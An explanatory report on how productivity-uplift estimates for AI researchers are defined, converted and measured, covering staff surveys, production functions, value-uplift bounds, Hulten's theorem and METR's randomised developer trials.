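# Estimating AI research uplift from human productivity studies, and why the estimates may not transfer to autonomous research

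## What an uplift estimate measures and how it enters forecasts

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's or an organisation's output compared with working without AI. An uplift of 2 means twice the output. AI companies and outside evaluators try to estimate uplift for AI researchers because their output improves the next AI system. Forecasters use these estimates to judge how fast AI is improving and how soon it might keep improving without human researchers.

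In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its technical staff had estimated in a survey that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But in the system card, the technical and safety document that accompanies a model, Anthropic estimated that its overall rate of progress had increased by less than a factor of 2. By October, the average estimate in staff polls had risen to about 12 times, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), while METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

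The high and low figures can both be right. Staff answered a question about their own work, which is only one of the inputs that make models better. How much a fourfold gain in that work improves models depends on the other inputs and how they all combine.

### The work and its inputs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same data if the hardest documents came last. Someone has to write code to reorder the data, train a few small models with and without the reordering, and check that the difference is more than noise. If the idea holds up, the team tries it on larger models before using it in the next big training run.

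The larger trials are hard to skip because some techniques fail on small models but work on large ones. One interviewee made this point in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. For example, training a model on human ratings of its answers may not help GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, although it works on the much larger GPT-4.

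In this picture, labour supplies the ideas, the code and the judgement about what to try and which results to trust. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. Together they produce algorithmic progress, which means getting better models from a given amount of training compute. Training compute is the computing power used to train the models that result from the research.

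AI does not help equally with every part of research. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still lagged far behind them in choosing goals.

If a better training recipe produces the same model with a third of the computing power, the gain equals a threefold increase in hardware. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) therefore treats overall AI capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, known as effective compute. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so speeding up one of them speeds up the total by a smaller factor.

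### From a saved hour to a better model

An uplift estimate usually starts at somebody's desk and has to end at AI progress as a whole. Four conversions lie in between.

1. From time saved on a task to the value of a person's work. People may spend the saved time on things that were barely worth doing.
2. From the value of each person's work to the labour input of the organisation. Work that one person finishes sooner may only wait longer for the next person.
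3. From labour input to algorithmic progress. More ideas do not bring more experiment compute to test them with, and good ideas get harder to find.
4. From algorithmic progress to overall AI progress. Part of the improvement in models comes from growth in training compute, which faster researchers do not speed up.

The starting figure can be wrong because people misjudge how much time a tool saves them. Even a perfectly accurate figure for time saved would need all four conversions.

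Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the job. Nobody had been about to spend four years on it, so the estimate overstates the time saved, and it doesn't measure what the fixes were worth to the company. Value uplift is the factor by which the value of a person's total output rises, after allowing for such changes in the work people do.

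As for the second conversion, Anthropic found that once staff were producing much more code, human review became a bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, describes the general case, in which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speedup of the whole. If coding fills half of a researcher's week, the other work still takes half a week even if AI makes coding instantaneous, so faster coding can at most double the researcher's overall speed.

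For the organisation as a whole, forecasters need a measure of labour that already accounts for such bottlenecks. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a thought experiment in which everyone at the company works without AI but does everything faster, including meetings and thinking. The serial labour acceleration is the speedup at which the company would be indifferent between this arrangement and its present situation. The parallel labour acceleration is the factor by which the staff would have to grow, without AI, to match what they now achieve with it. This factor is usually larger, because ten people seldom get done in a day what one person gets done in ten days.

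Anthropic's figure of 4 came from individuals describing their own productivity, which puts it near the start of the chain. Redwood Research's best guess for the serial labour acceleration at the same company was about 1.55, with low confidence. If that guess is roughly right, more than half of the apparent gain disappears before accounting for compute.

### Production functions

The third conversion needs a production function, which is a rule that turns amounts of labour and experiment compute into an amount of research. In most of the production functions used here, research goes twice as fast if staff work twice as fast and also have twice the experiment compute. The functions differ in how much research speeds up when labour grows but compute does not.

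The result then depends on how well labour can replace compute. Researchers with time to spare can design better experiments, catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless runs early, so they learn more from each unit of compute. Forethought's interviewees disagreed about how much this would help, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is near zero, the scarcer input limits output.

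The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of exactly 1. It raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With equal weights,

research = labour^0.5 × compute^0.5

so that four times the labour on the same compute gives twice the research. Sixteen times the labour gives four times the research, and so on without limit. Compute slows things down and never stops them.

The constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES, is the wider family to which Cobb-Douglas belongs. Its elasticity can take any fixed value. With equal weights again,

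research = (0.5 × labour^r + 0.5 × compute^r)^(1/r)

where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − r). Setting r to −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5. Four times the labour then yields 1.6 times the research, and no amount of labour can ever yield more than twice as much. With an elasticity of zero, extra labour on the same compute yields nothing.

| Labour multiplied by | Research, elasticity 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Research, elasticity 0.5 | Research, elasticity 0 |
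|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 900 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At a labour factor of 4, the first two columns are too close for any existing measurement to distinguish, but at 900 they differ by a factor of 15. This is awkward for forecasters, who can observe only the small factors but want to know about the large ones.

The 900 comes from Forethought's March 2024 interviews. The interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that each think 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers guessed that overall AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. They stressed how unsure they were, and there were only five of them, all from the interviewers' own networks. Their guesses cover much the same range as the table, so they don't narrow down the elasticity either.

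Anthropic's system card uses "elasticity" in a different sense. Its "elasticity of progress to researcher output" is the percentage by which progress speeds up when researcher output rises by one per cent. In the Cobb-Douglas example above, the elasticity of research to labour is 0.5, while the elasticity of substitution is 1.

The last conversion is from faster algorithmic progress to faster overall AI progress. Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI might advance, guessed in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 that software improvements of all kinds had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years, and compute the rest. If the staff's factor of 4 is generously treated as true serial labour acceleration, Cobb-Douglas with equal weights doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. With training compute growing as before and Davidson's half as the weight on software, overall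 progress is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research, which gives labour and algorithms somewhat more weight, gets 1.75. Under either set of weights, a company's staff can be four times as productive without its overall progress doubling. Starting from a serial labour acceleration of 1.55 instead, the first calculation gives about 1.1.

The same calculation applied to October's factor of 12 gives 2.2, close to METR's estimate of about 2. This agreement means little, because the weights are guesses and the polls were informal, with staff voting by emoji.

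### Optimisation power, recalcitrance and the crossover

Forecasters had a framework for such questions before there was any uplift to measure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the rate at which an AI system improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system further. The equation is true by definition and yields no predictions on its own, but to use it a forecaster must take a view on both terms. If effort doubles while the next improvement becomes twice as hard to find, the system improves no faster than before.

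Uplift studies provide evidence about the numerator, which can be estimated from staff, AI and compute using a production function. They provide almost no information about the denominator. Cotra argues that the denominator matters more as progress speeds up, because researchers who move faster also use up the easy discoveries faster. On her account, a one-off rise in labour produces only a temporary burst of progress, and uplift has to keep rising to sustain a faster pace without extra compute.

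Bostrom distinguished the optimisation power that comes from people, in the project or in the wider world, from the power that comes from the AI system itself. At first people supply nearly all of it. He called the point at which the system begins to supply most of it the crossover. After the crossover, each improvement to the system increases the main source of further improvement. If the system's contribution grows in proportion to its ability and recalcitrance stays constant, ability grows exponentially. But a crossover does not guarantee an explosion, because progress can still slow down if recalcitrance rises steeply enough.

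Before the crossover, the pace of AI depends largely on things that change slowly, such as how many able people a company can hire, so past trends are a reasonable guide, but they may not be afterward. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the extreme case, in which automation of AI research compounds until it yields the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold scale-up within a year. The company treats a doubling of its pace of progress as a possible early warning of this.

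Forecasters can treat an uplift figure as extra labour, which makes future progress arrive sooner, or as evidence of how capable AI already is, and hence how near the crossover might be. The second use can change a forecast far more. For example, Redwood Research's tentative median forecast put an AI that could automate coding four years away. Convincing evidence of a serial labour acceleration of 4 at Anthropic would have cut that to about 1.3 years, and almost all of the change would have come from concluding that AI was further along than it had seemed.

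### Assisted and autonomous research

That second use relies on an assumption about assisted and autonomous research. In assisted research, people choose the problems, steer the AI and judge its results. In autonomous research, AI does all of this without people. There are many degrees in between, and Chan and colleagues describe a range from using AI to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage.

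Finding out which kind a given result belongs to can take some investigation. In the first weeks that Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview, some claimed that the model had independently made major research contributions. The company followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had first seemed or different in nature. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

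The distinction also separates two of the futures that Anthropic describes in *When AI builds itself*. In one, people still set directions and judge results while AI does most of the work in between. In the other, AI systems design and build their own successors, and the pace depends on compute and on how efficiently the systems learn to use it. Assisted research alone could greatly change the pace, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

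The staff figures of 4 and 12 describe people working with AI. Suppose a researcher gets four times as much done with AI as she did alone. One forecaster might infer that AI now does three quarters of the work and will soon be able to do the rest. Another might answer that the AI's share was useful only because she chose the problem and threw out the bad results. The question of transfer is how well a gain measured on the researcher and AI together predicts what the AI would achieve without her.

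## Choosing which productivity gain to estimate

The figure of 4 from Anthropic's staff could mean a fourfold increase in the number of tasks they finished, the time those tasks would have taken without AI, or the value of the results. These three increases can differ severalfold for the same person in the same week.

METR (2026) describes an academic who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to make a small website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand, and spends the rest of the week as before. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks. The academic could truthfully report being almost four times as productive, although nine tenths of the week is unchanged and the website wouldn't have been worth making by hand.

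Anthropic staff commonly report gains of that size on single tasks. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of them say a task that suits AI now takes a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. That is a speedup of at least 4, but only on tasks that AI is good at, so it does not mean that the company's staff get four times as much done overall.

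### Four meanings at the level of a company

In Redwood Research's essay on the figure of 4, Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes four things the number might mean, each of which takes a different question to elicit.

| Quantity | Question |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | If everyone did everything X times faster but had no AI, at what X would the company be as productive as it is now? |
| Parallel labour acceleration | If the company had X times as many people but no AI, at what X would it be as productive as it is now? |
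| Acceleration of current work | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |
| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work, such as lines of code, does AI do? |

In the parallel question, the extra people have the same mix of skills as the current staff and already know the company, so nobody loses time training them. A parallel factor is still worth less than a serial factor of the same size, because much of research has to happen in order. Researchers can't design the follow-up to an experiment before seeing its result, for example. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the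 production line would let them test many changes at once, so the gap between a parallel and a serial factor depends on the engineers' tools as well as their number.

Raising the growth in headcount to a power below 1 is one way to quantify the penalty. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare imaginary AI companies of different sizes. Their comparison roughly corresponds to a power of 0.7 for growth from 800 to 4,000 employees and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. Multiplying staff by 5 then gives a factor of 3.1 in the first case, and multiplying it by 50 gives only 3.2 in the second. These powers are assumptions for a thought experiment, and nobody has measured them at an AI company. If they are about right, a parallel labour acceleration of 4 is equivalent to a serial one of between 1.5 and 2.6.

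The fraction of work done by AI is the hardest of the four measures to convert into another. If coding used to fill half of a researcher's week and AI now writes 90% of the code, then by Amdahl's law the researcher is only about 1.8 times as fast, not ten times. Even that figure leaves out the time spent learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it isn't obvious whether that time should count as the researcher's work or the AI's.

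A reader of the essay objected on Redwood Research's site that the last two quantities in the table are nearly useless because they ignore that AI changes which work a company does. The reader saw a smaller problem with the serial and parallel questions. Even very fast people without AI would write less code than people with AI do now, because coding would still be slow relative to their other work, and they would do more of something else. The imagined company and the real one would produce different things, so anyone answering the serial question has to judge whether the two outputs are worth the same, which is harder than guessing how long a job would have taken.

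### Old tasks, new tasks and value

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models what happens when people change which tasks they do. A person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, each of which takes a certain time, and chooses the mix that produces the most value, whether that means profit, papers or something else. AI then reduces the time some tasks take, and the person chooses the mix again.

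The old tasks are the mix that the person would choose without AI. The new tasks are the mix that the person chooses when AI is available, including any that are still done by hand. This gives three measures:

- uplift on old tasks = time the old tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- uplift on new tasks = time the new tasks take without AI ÷ time they take with AI
- value uplift = value of the new tasks ÷ value of the old tasks

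Assume that doing twice as much of everything produces twice the value. Then value uplift has to lie between the other two.

Uplift on old tasks is a lower limit on value uplift. Suppose uplift on old tasks is 2. With AI, a person could then do the old week's work twice in a week and produce twice the old value. They would choose a different mix of tasks only if it were worth at least as much, so value uplift is at least 2.

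To find the upper limit, suppose that uplift on new tasks is 5. The work the person does in a week with AI would then take five weeks without it, so in one week the person could have done a fifth of that work and produced a fifth of its value. The person chose the old mix of tasks instead, so that mix must have been worth at least as much. Value uplift is therefore at most 5.

The same steps work for any numbers, so

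uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

Economists know this result from measuring the cost of living, with prices in place of time and goods in place of tasks. A Laspeyres price index tracks the cost of the basket of goods people used to buy. It overstates the cost of living because shoppers switch to goods that have become relatively cheap. A Paasche index tracks the basket they buy now and understates the cost of living. The economist Konüs showed in 1924 that the true index lies between the two. Uplift on old tasks is 1 divided by a Laspeyres index of the time tasks take, and uplift on new tasks is 1 divided by a Paasche index. Uplift is lower on the old tasks because the Laspeyres index is the larger of the two.

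People divide their time according to how much faster they think AI makes them, so the inequality can fail if they are wrong. METR adds that some people use AI on a task today mainly to get better at using it later, and that there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks. If these problems are large enough, uplift on new tasks could be lower than uplift on old tasks.

The assumption about doubling may also fail, since a second literature review on the same question is worth less than the first. Value uplift then has to be defined as the time it would take to produce a given amount of value without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. This ratio depends on whether the amount chosen is what the person produced before AI or what they produce now.

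The upper limit still holds after this change when the amount is today's output, and it also applies to a whole company. If last week's work would have taken five times as long without AI, staff who worked five times as fast could have done all of it in a week without AI, and the company would be no worse off. Serial labour acceleration therefore cannot exceed the acceleration of current work. It will usually be lower, because people that fast would find better things to do than repeat work chosen to suit AI.

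### A worked example

METR illustrates the three measures with a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on documents and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. A document takes an hour. A pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value of a day's work is

value = √(documents × pull requests)

so that neither is worth anything without the other. Under this rule the engineer does best by spending half the day on each, whatever they cost.

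| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in a day | 4 | 4 |
| Pull requests in a day | 0.8 | 4 |
| Value of the day's work | 1.79 | 4 |
| Hours needed for the old tasks | 8 | 4.8 |
| Hours needed for the new tasks | 24 | 8 |

Uplift on old tasks is 8 ÷ 4.8 = 1.67, value uplift is 4 ÷ 1.79 = 2.24, and uplift on new tasks is 24 ÷ 8 = 3. All three describe the same engineer with the same tool. Other speedups on pull requests, with the same rule for value, give these results:

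| Speedup on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Value uplift | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3 |
| 7 | 1.75 | 2.65 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 50.5 |

For a small speedup, it hardly matters which measure a forecaster uses. If an engineer reports a factor of 4 after thinking about the new tasks, the value uplift is about 2.65 and the uplift on old tasks is 1.75. At a speedup of 100, the limits are so far apart that a forecaster who knows both still knows little about value. Uplift on old tasks never reaches 2, because work on documents took up half of the old day and AI doesn't speed it up.

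Value uplift stays well above the lower limit in this example because pull requests are useful and the engineer had been short of them, whereas the academic with the website had no such shortage.

### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because they have AI, and that would otherwise take far too long. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, compares AI to a drop in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, with other car prices unchanged. Drivers who switch to Cadillacs are better off, but by less than the old price difference, which they had never been willing to pay.

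In Cunningham's example, someone spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT do literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Measured by how long the work would take without ChatGPT, this person does about sixteen hours of work in an eight-hour day. But nobody was going to spend eight hours every day on literature reviews. Cunningham and Whitfill, who wrote *Formal Uplift*, give a similar example. One of them began building small apps for personal use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken him months took minutes. They still judge the gain to be modest, because he had done almost no such programming before, even when earlier tools made it easier.

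Research groups now generate plenty of code that they would never have written by hand. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, lists examples from colleagues there, including a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, a web page for following long-running AI agents, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

People's choices put upper and lower bounds on the value of a Cadillac task. Suppose a tool takes one hour to build with AI and would take 25 by hand. Nobody built it by hand, so it was presumably worth less than 25 hours of ordinary work. Somebody now spends an hour building it, so it is presumably worth at least one. Kwa thinks that most people at METR get a speedup of less than 25 on such code, and concludes that it must be worth at least 4% as much as ordinary code that would take equally long to write by hand. These bounds are far apart, and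 the lower one assumes that people don't build tools just because they enjoy it.

The productivity gain depends on where in the range a task falls. A tool that takes an hour to make and is worth exactly one hour of ordinary work adds nothing, because its maker could have spent the hour on something equally good. By the same reasoning, Claude's 800 fixes at Anthropic were worth less than four years of an engineer's other work, but they could still have been worth a lot. A large time saving on work that nobody would otherwise have done is therefore weak evidence of either a large or a small gain.

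Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks help explain why workers say AI makes them 2 to 10 times as productive while national output has grown only modestly. The equivalent at an AI company would be staff reporting large productivity gains in a poll while the company's models improve at about the usual pace.

### Hulten's theorem

Often nobody has a full list of what people did before and after AI, so estimates start from the share of working time that AI affects and the speedup on that share. Under Hulten's theorem (Charles Hulten, 1978), a small improvement raises total output by that share multiplied by the percentage improvement. If AI makes someone 1% faster at tasks that fill a tenth of the week, total output rises by 0.1%. Rearranging the week afterwards would add almost nothing, because the change is so small.

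A large speedup amounts to many small ones in a row. If the sped-up tasks keep the same share of working time throughout, the small gains add up to

gain in output ≈ share × ln(speedup)

where ln is the natural logarithm. METR applies this to an estimate that Tamkin and McCrory made from conversations with Claude in 2025. People regularly used Claude for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and using it cut the time for a task by 80%, which is a speedup of 5. The formula gives 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.18, in line with their published gain of around 17%.

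The result depends on the assumption that the share stays the same. This holds when the elasticity of substitution between the sped-up tasks and the rest of the person's work is exactly 1. (The same term described labour and compute earlier, but here it concerns the tasks within one person's week.) If the tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, people move their time towards whatever AI has not sped up. If they are close substitutes, people move towards what it has. Cunningham calculates the gain in output for each case:

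| Elasticity between tasks | 1.1 times faster on half of the old week | 5 times faster on a tenth of the old week | 5 times faster on a tenth of the new week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 4.8% | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 12% | 26% |
| 1 (Hulten's formula) | 4.9% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 40% | 8.7% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10% | 400% | impossible |

A speedup of 1.1 raises output by about 5% unless the tasks are nearly perfect substitutes. With a speedup of 5, the gain can range from 8.7% to 400%. If the share of time spent on the affected tasks was measured before people used AI, Hulten's formula overstates the gain for complements and understates it for close substitutes. If the share comes from a survey of how people spend their time now, the formula understates the gain for complements and overstates it for close substitutes. An estimate from a study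 that doesn't say when it measured the share could therefore be too high or too low.

Measuring how people divide their week both before and after they start using AI can give a better estimate. For example, AI might make some tasks that used to fill 10% of the week five times faster. If those tasks now fill 36% of the week, the elasticity of substitution between them and other tasks is about 2, and output has risen by 40%. If they now fill about 2%, the elasticity is near zero, and output has risen by less than 9%.

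Even this fails for Cadillac tasks, because the elasticity changes as the price falls. Cunningham imagines a technology that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. Most people spend almost nothing on gold, so judging by their old spending, the invention is worth almost nothing to them. Later they buy many things made of gold, which take up 1% of their income. Those things would have cost a whole year's income at the old price, so judging by their new spending, the invention seems to have doubled what they can afford. Finding the true gain would require knowing how much gold people buy at every price in between. For AI, that means knowing what people would do with their time at each level of speedup.

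METR thinks the 17% is probably too high for a related reason. Tamkin and McCrory sorted conversations into the job tasks listed in O\*NET, a catalogue of occupations, each of which covers many pieces of work. Claude may well make someone five times faster at translating the paragraphs they give it, without making them five times faster at all the translation they used to do. People can shift towards the pieces that suit AI while spending the same total time on translation, and this shift would not show up in the O\*NET categories. They are also more likely to use Claude for the tasks where it helps most. Failures also matter, and The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company halved a related projection for the US economy after counting how often Claude did not complete a task.

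Cunningham guesses that AI mostly speeds up substitutes, such as fact-checking and charts that he would not otherwise have made. If so, an estimate based on the small share of the week these tasks took before AI can miss a large gain, while one based on the large share they take with AI can make a small gain look large.

### Matching the question to the purpose

Forecasting AI progress requires an estimate of serial labour acceleration. It is the only one of these measures that expresses the whole organisation's labour as speed and accounts for both changes in tasks and people waiting on one another. Serial labour acceleration is hard to estimate, so it matters who is asked. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different measures and have thought about forecasting than from a representative sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity,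 because they already have to decide which AI tools are worth paying for.

Value uplift suits a study of individuals. METR asks how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This is the ratio of times from the model, measured at today's level of output. For the parallel version, METR asks how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would have to hire to replace the respondent. An employer deciding between more staff and more AI would want that number.

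Uplift on old tasks is useful as a cautious lower limit and for comparing successive models on a fixed set of work. To measure it, researchers could ask, "Think of the work you would have done last week if AI did not exist. How much of the week would that work have taken you with AI?" People who have used AI every day for two years may find it hard to imagine what they would have done without it.

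The easiest question to answer is how long last week's work would have taken without AI. The answer gives uplift on new tasks, which is an upper limit on value uplift. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) likewise treats its time-savings figures as a soft upper bound.

Vaguer questions let respondents choose which gain to report. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, staff could answer that they got 20–40% "more done in the same time". Someone could reasonably choose that answer after building three dashboards that nobody needed or after finishing a good experiment early. METR criticised the framing of the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and suspects that the company's staff tend to answer for their new tasks. When METR asked technical workers elsewhere about speed and value separately, the median answer was 3× for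 speed and between 1.4× and 2× for value.

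## Measuring the gain with randomised trials and surveys

Those medians show what people believe about their own work. A randomised trial measures how long the work takes with and without AI, using chance to decide whether a person may use AI for a task. METR has run two such trials with software developers. In the first, it also asked the developers how much AI had helped them, and METR knows of no other study that compares measured and perceived gains in the same people.

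### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs and planned features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, but they could use other AI tools or none.

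Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51%, but they counted outputs such as lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing wordier code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by having the developers define every task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI for it. The researchers paid them $150 an hour, which gave them no reason to hurry, but this was equally true with and without AI.

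The developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A plain comparison of average times gives 34%, but the tasks where AI was allowed were by chance slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without it. The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for this difference.

An uplift estimate needs a speed factor, which follows from the change in time:

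speed factor = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)

The change in completion time is negative when AI saves time. Taking 20% less time gives a speed multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and taking 19% longer gives 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84. The slowdown contradicted what the developers expected and what 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts forecast when Becker and colleagues asked them.

| | Change in time with AI | Speed factor |
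|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84 |

The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take a long time. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI on those times, and they barely changed their minds after many hours of using it.

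To find out where the time went, Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the work. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they knew their projects so well that it could add little, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers had built up over the years. The trial was too small to confirm any of these separately. The evidence was unclear for ten other explanations, including that developers accepted slower work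 because it took less effort, which might also explain why the work felt faster.

Most of the five explanations apply less to someone writing a throwaway script for a new experiment than to someone maintaining a ten-year-old library. Research at an AI company involves both kinds of code, so 0.84 would have been a poor estimate of the gain there even in early 2025. The models in the trial are also long out of date. The result still matters because it shows how wrong skilled people can be about their own speed.

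### The follow-up of late 2025

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, as developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a coding task with little supervision. METR collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects.

| | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
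| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

Both of the later intervals include a factor of 1, so AI may have had no effect on either group. The returning developers seem to have gone from slower with AI to faster with it. METR thinks a change in this direction is likely, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of its size.

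The main problem is that some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. They probably expect the most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured gain too small.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

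Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, which is a speed factor of 1.9. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the trial shows a factor of 1. This understates the uplift on old tasks if the developer would have done the tenth task by hand. Otherwise, the old tasks are only the other nine, and 1 is the correct factor for them.

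METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by staying out of the trial or not submitting some tasks.

Finally, the time records are unreliable for people who run several agents at once. They often work on something else while an agent is busy, so it is hard for them to report how long each task took. If someone works on two tasks side by side for three hours and records three hours for each, the records show six hours of work instead of three.

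METR considers some other problems less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If people gave up on the hardest of these tasks, the ones they did finish make working without AI look faster than it is. Some also reported that code quality, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI, and a comparison of times doesn't measure these differences.

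METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower limit on the true gain. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error. But the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI, and AI company staff are probably more like them than like the developers who took part.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to estimate how much the missing work could matter. It estimated that AI shortened tasks by about 6% over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% for tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% for the rest. For the developer whom AI helped most, the estimate was 25%.

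TFD then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This raised the overall time saving to about 20%, a speed factor of 1.25. TFD deliberately chose values that make the gain look large, and the result is still far below what people report in surveys. However, the data can't show how much AI would have sped up the missing tasks. If AI shortens a task from twenty hours to two, the saving is 90%, well outside the range TFD assumed.

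METR is considering several new designs. Higher pay and shorter, more intensive trials might persuade more people to work without AI. METR could also set the tasks itself, so developers could not choose which to submit, although set tasks are less like real work. Or it could allow or forbid AI for everything a developer does during the trial. This would reduce the problem of withheld tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part, and chance differences between developers would make the effect harder to detect.

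Trials also become more expensive as AI improves. If AI makes people four times as fast, each task done without it takes four times as many paid hours as it would with AI.

### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys don't require anyone to give up AI. They are also cheap, and a company can run one about a model it has not released.

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. The medians of 3 for speed and 1.4 to 2 for value come from this survey. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated their uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

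The sample is not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may be people who have thought a lot about AI or have unusual views on it.

To check the answers about value, METR followed the questions about months and copies with a third, which asked what fraction of the value respondents would have produced without AI. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should answer one half, but the answers about months and fractions differed noticeably. METR had also expected people to give a higher number of copies than of months, because the parallel factor is usually larger, but the answers did not clearly show this.

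Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. METR also gave respondents points for anomalies in their answers, such as saying that AI had raised their speed but lowered the value of their work, and removed the ten people with the most points. The most common anomaly was reporting shares of working time that added up to far more than 100%. Only about a third of respondents had no anomalies.

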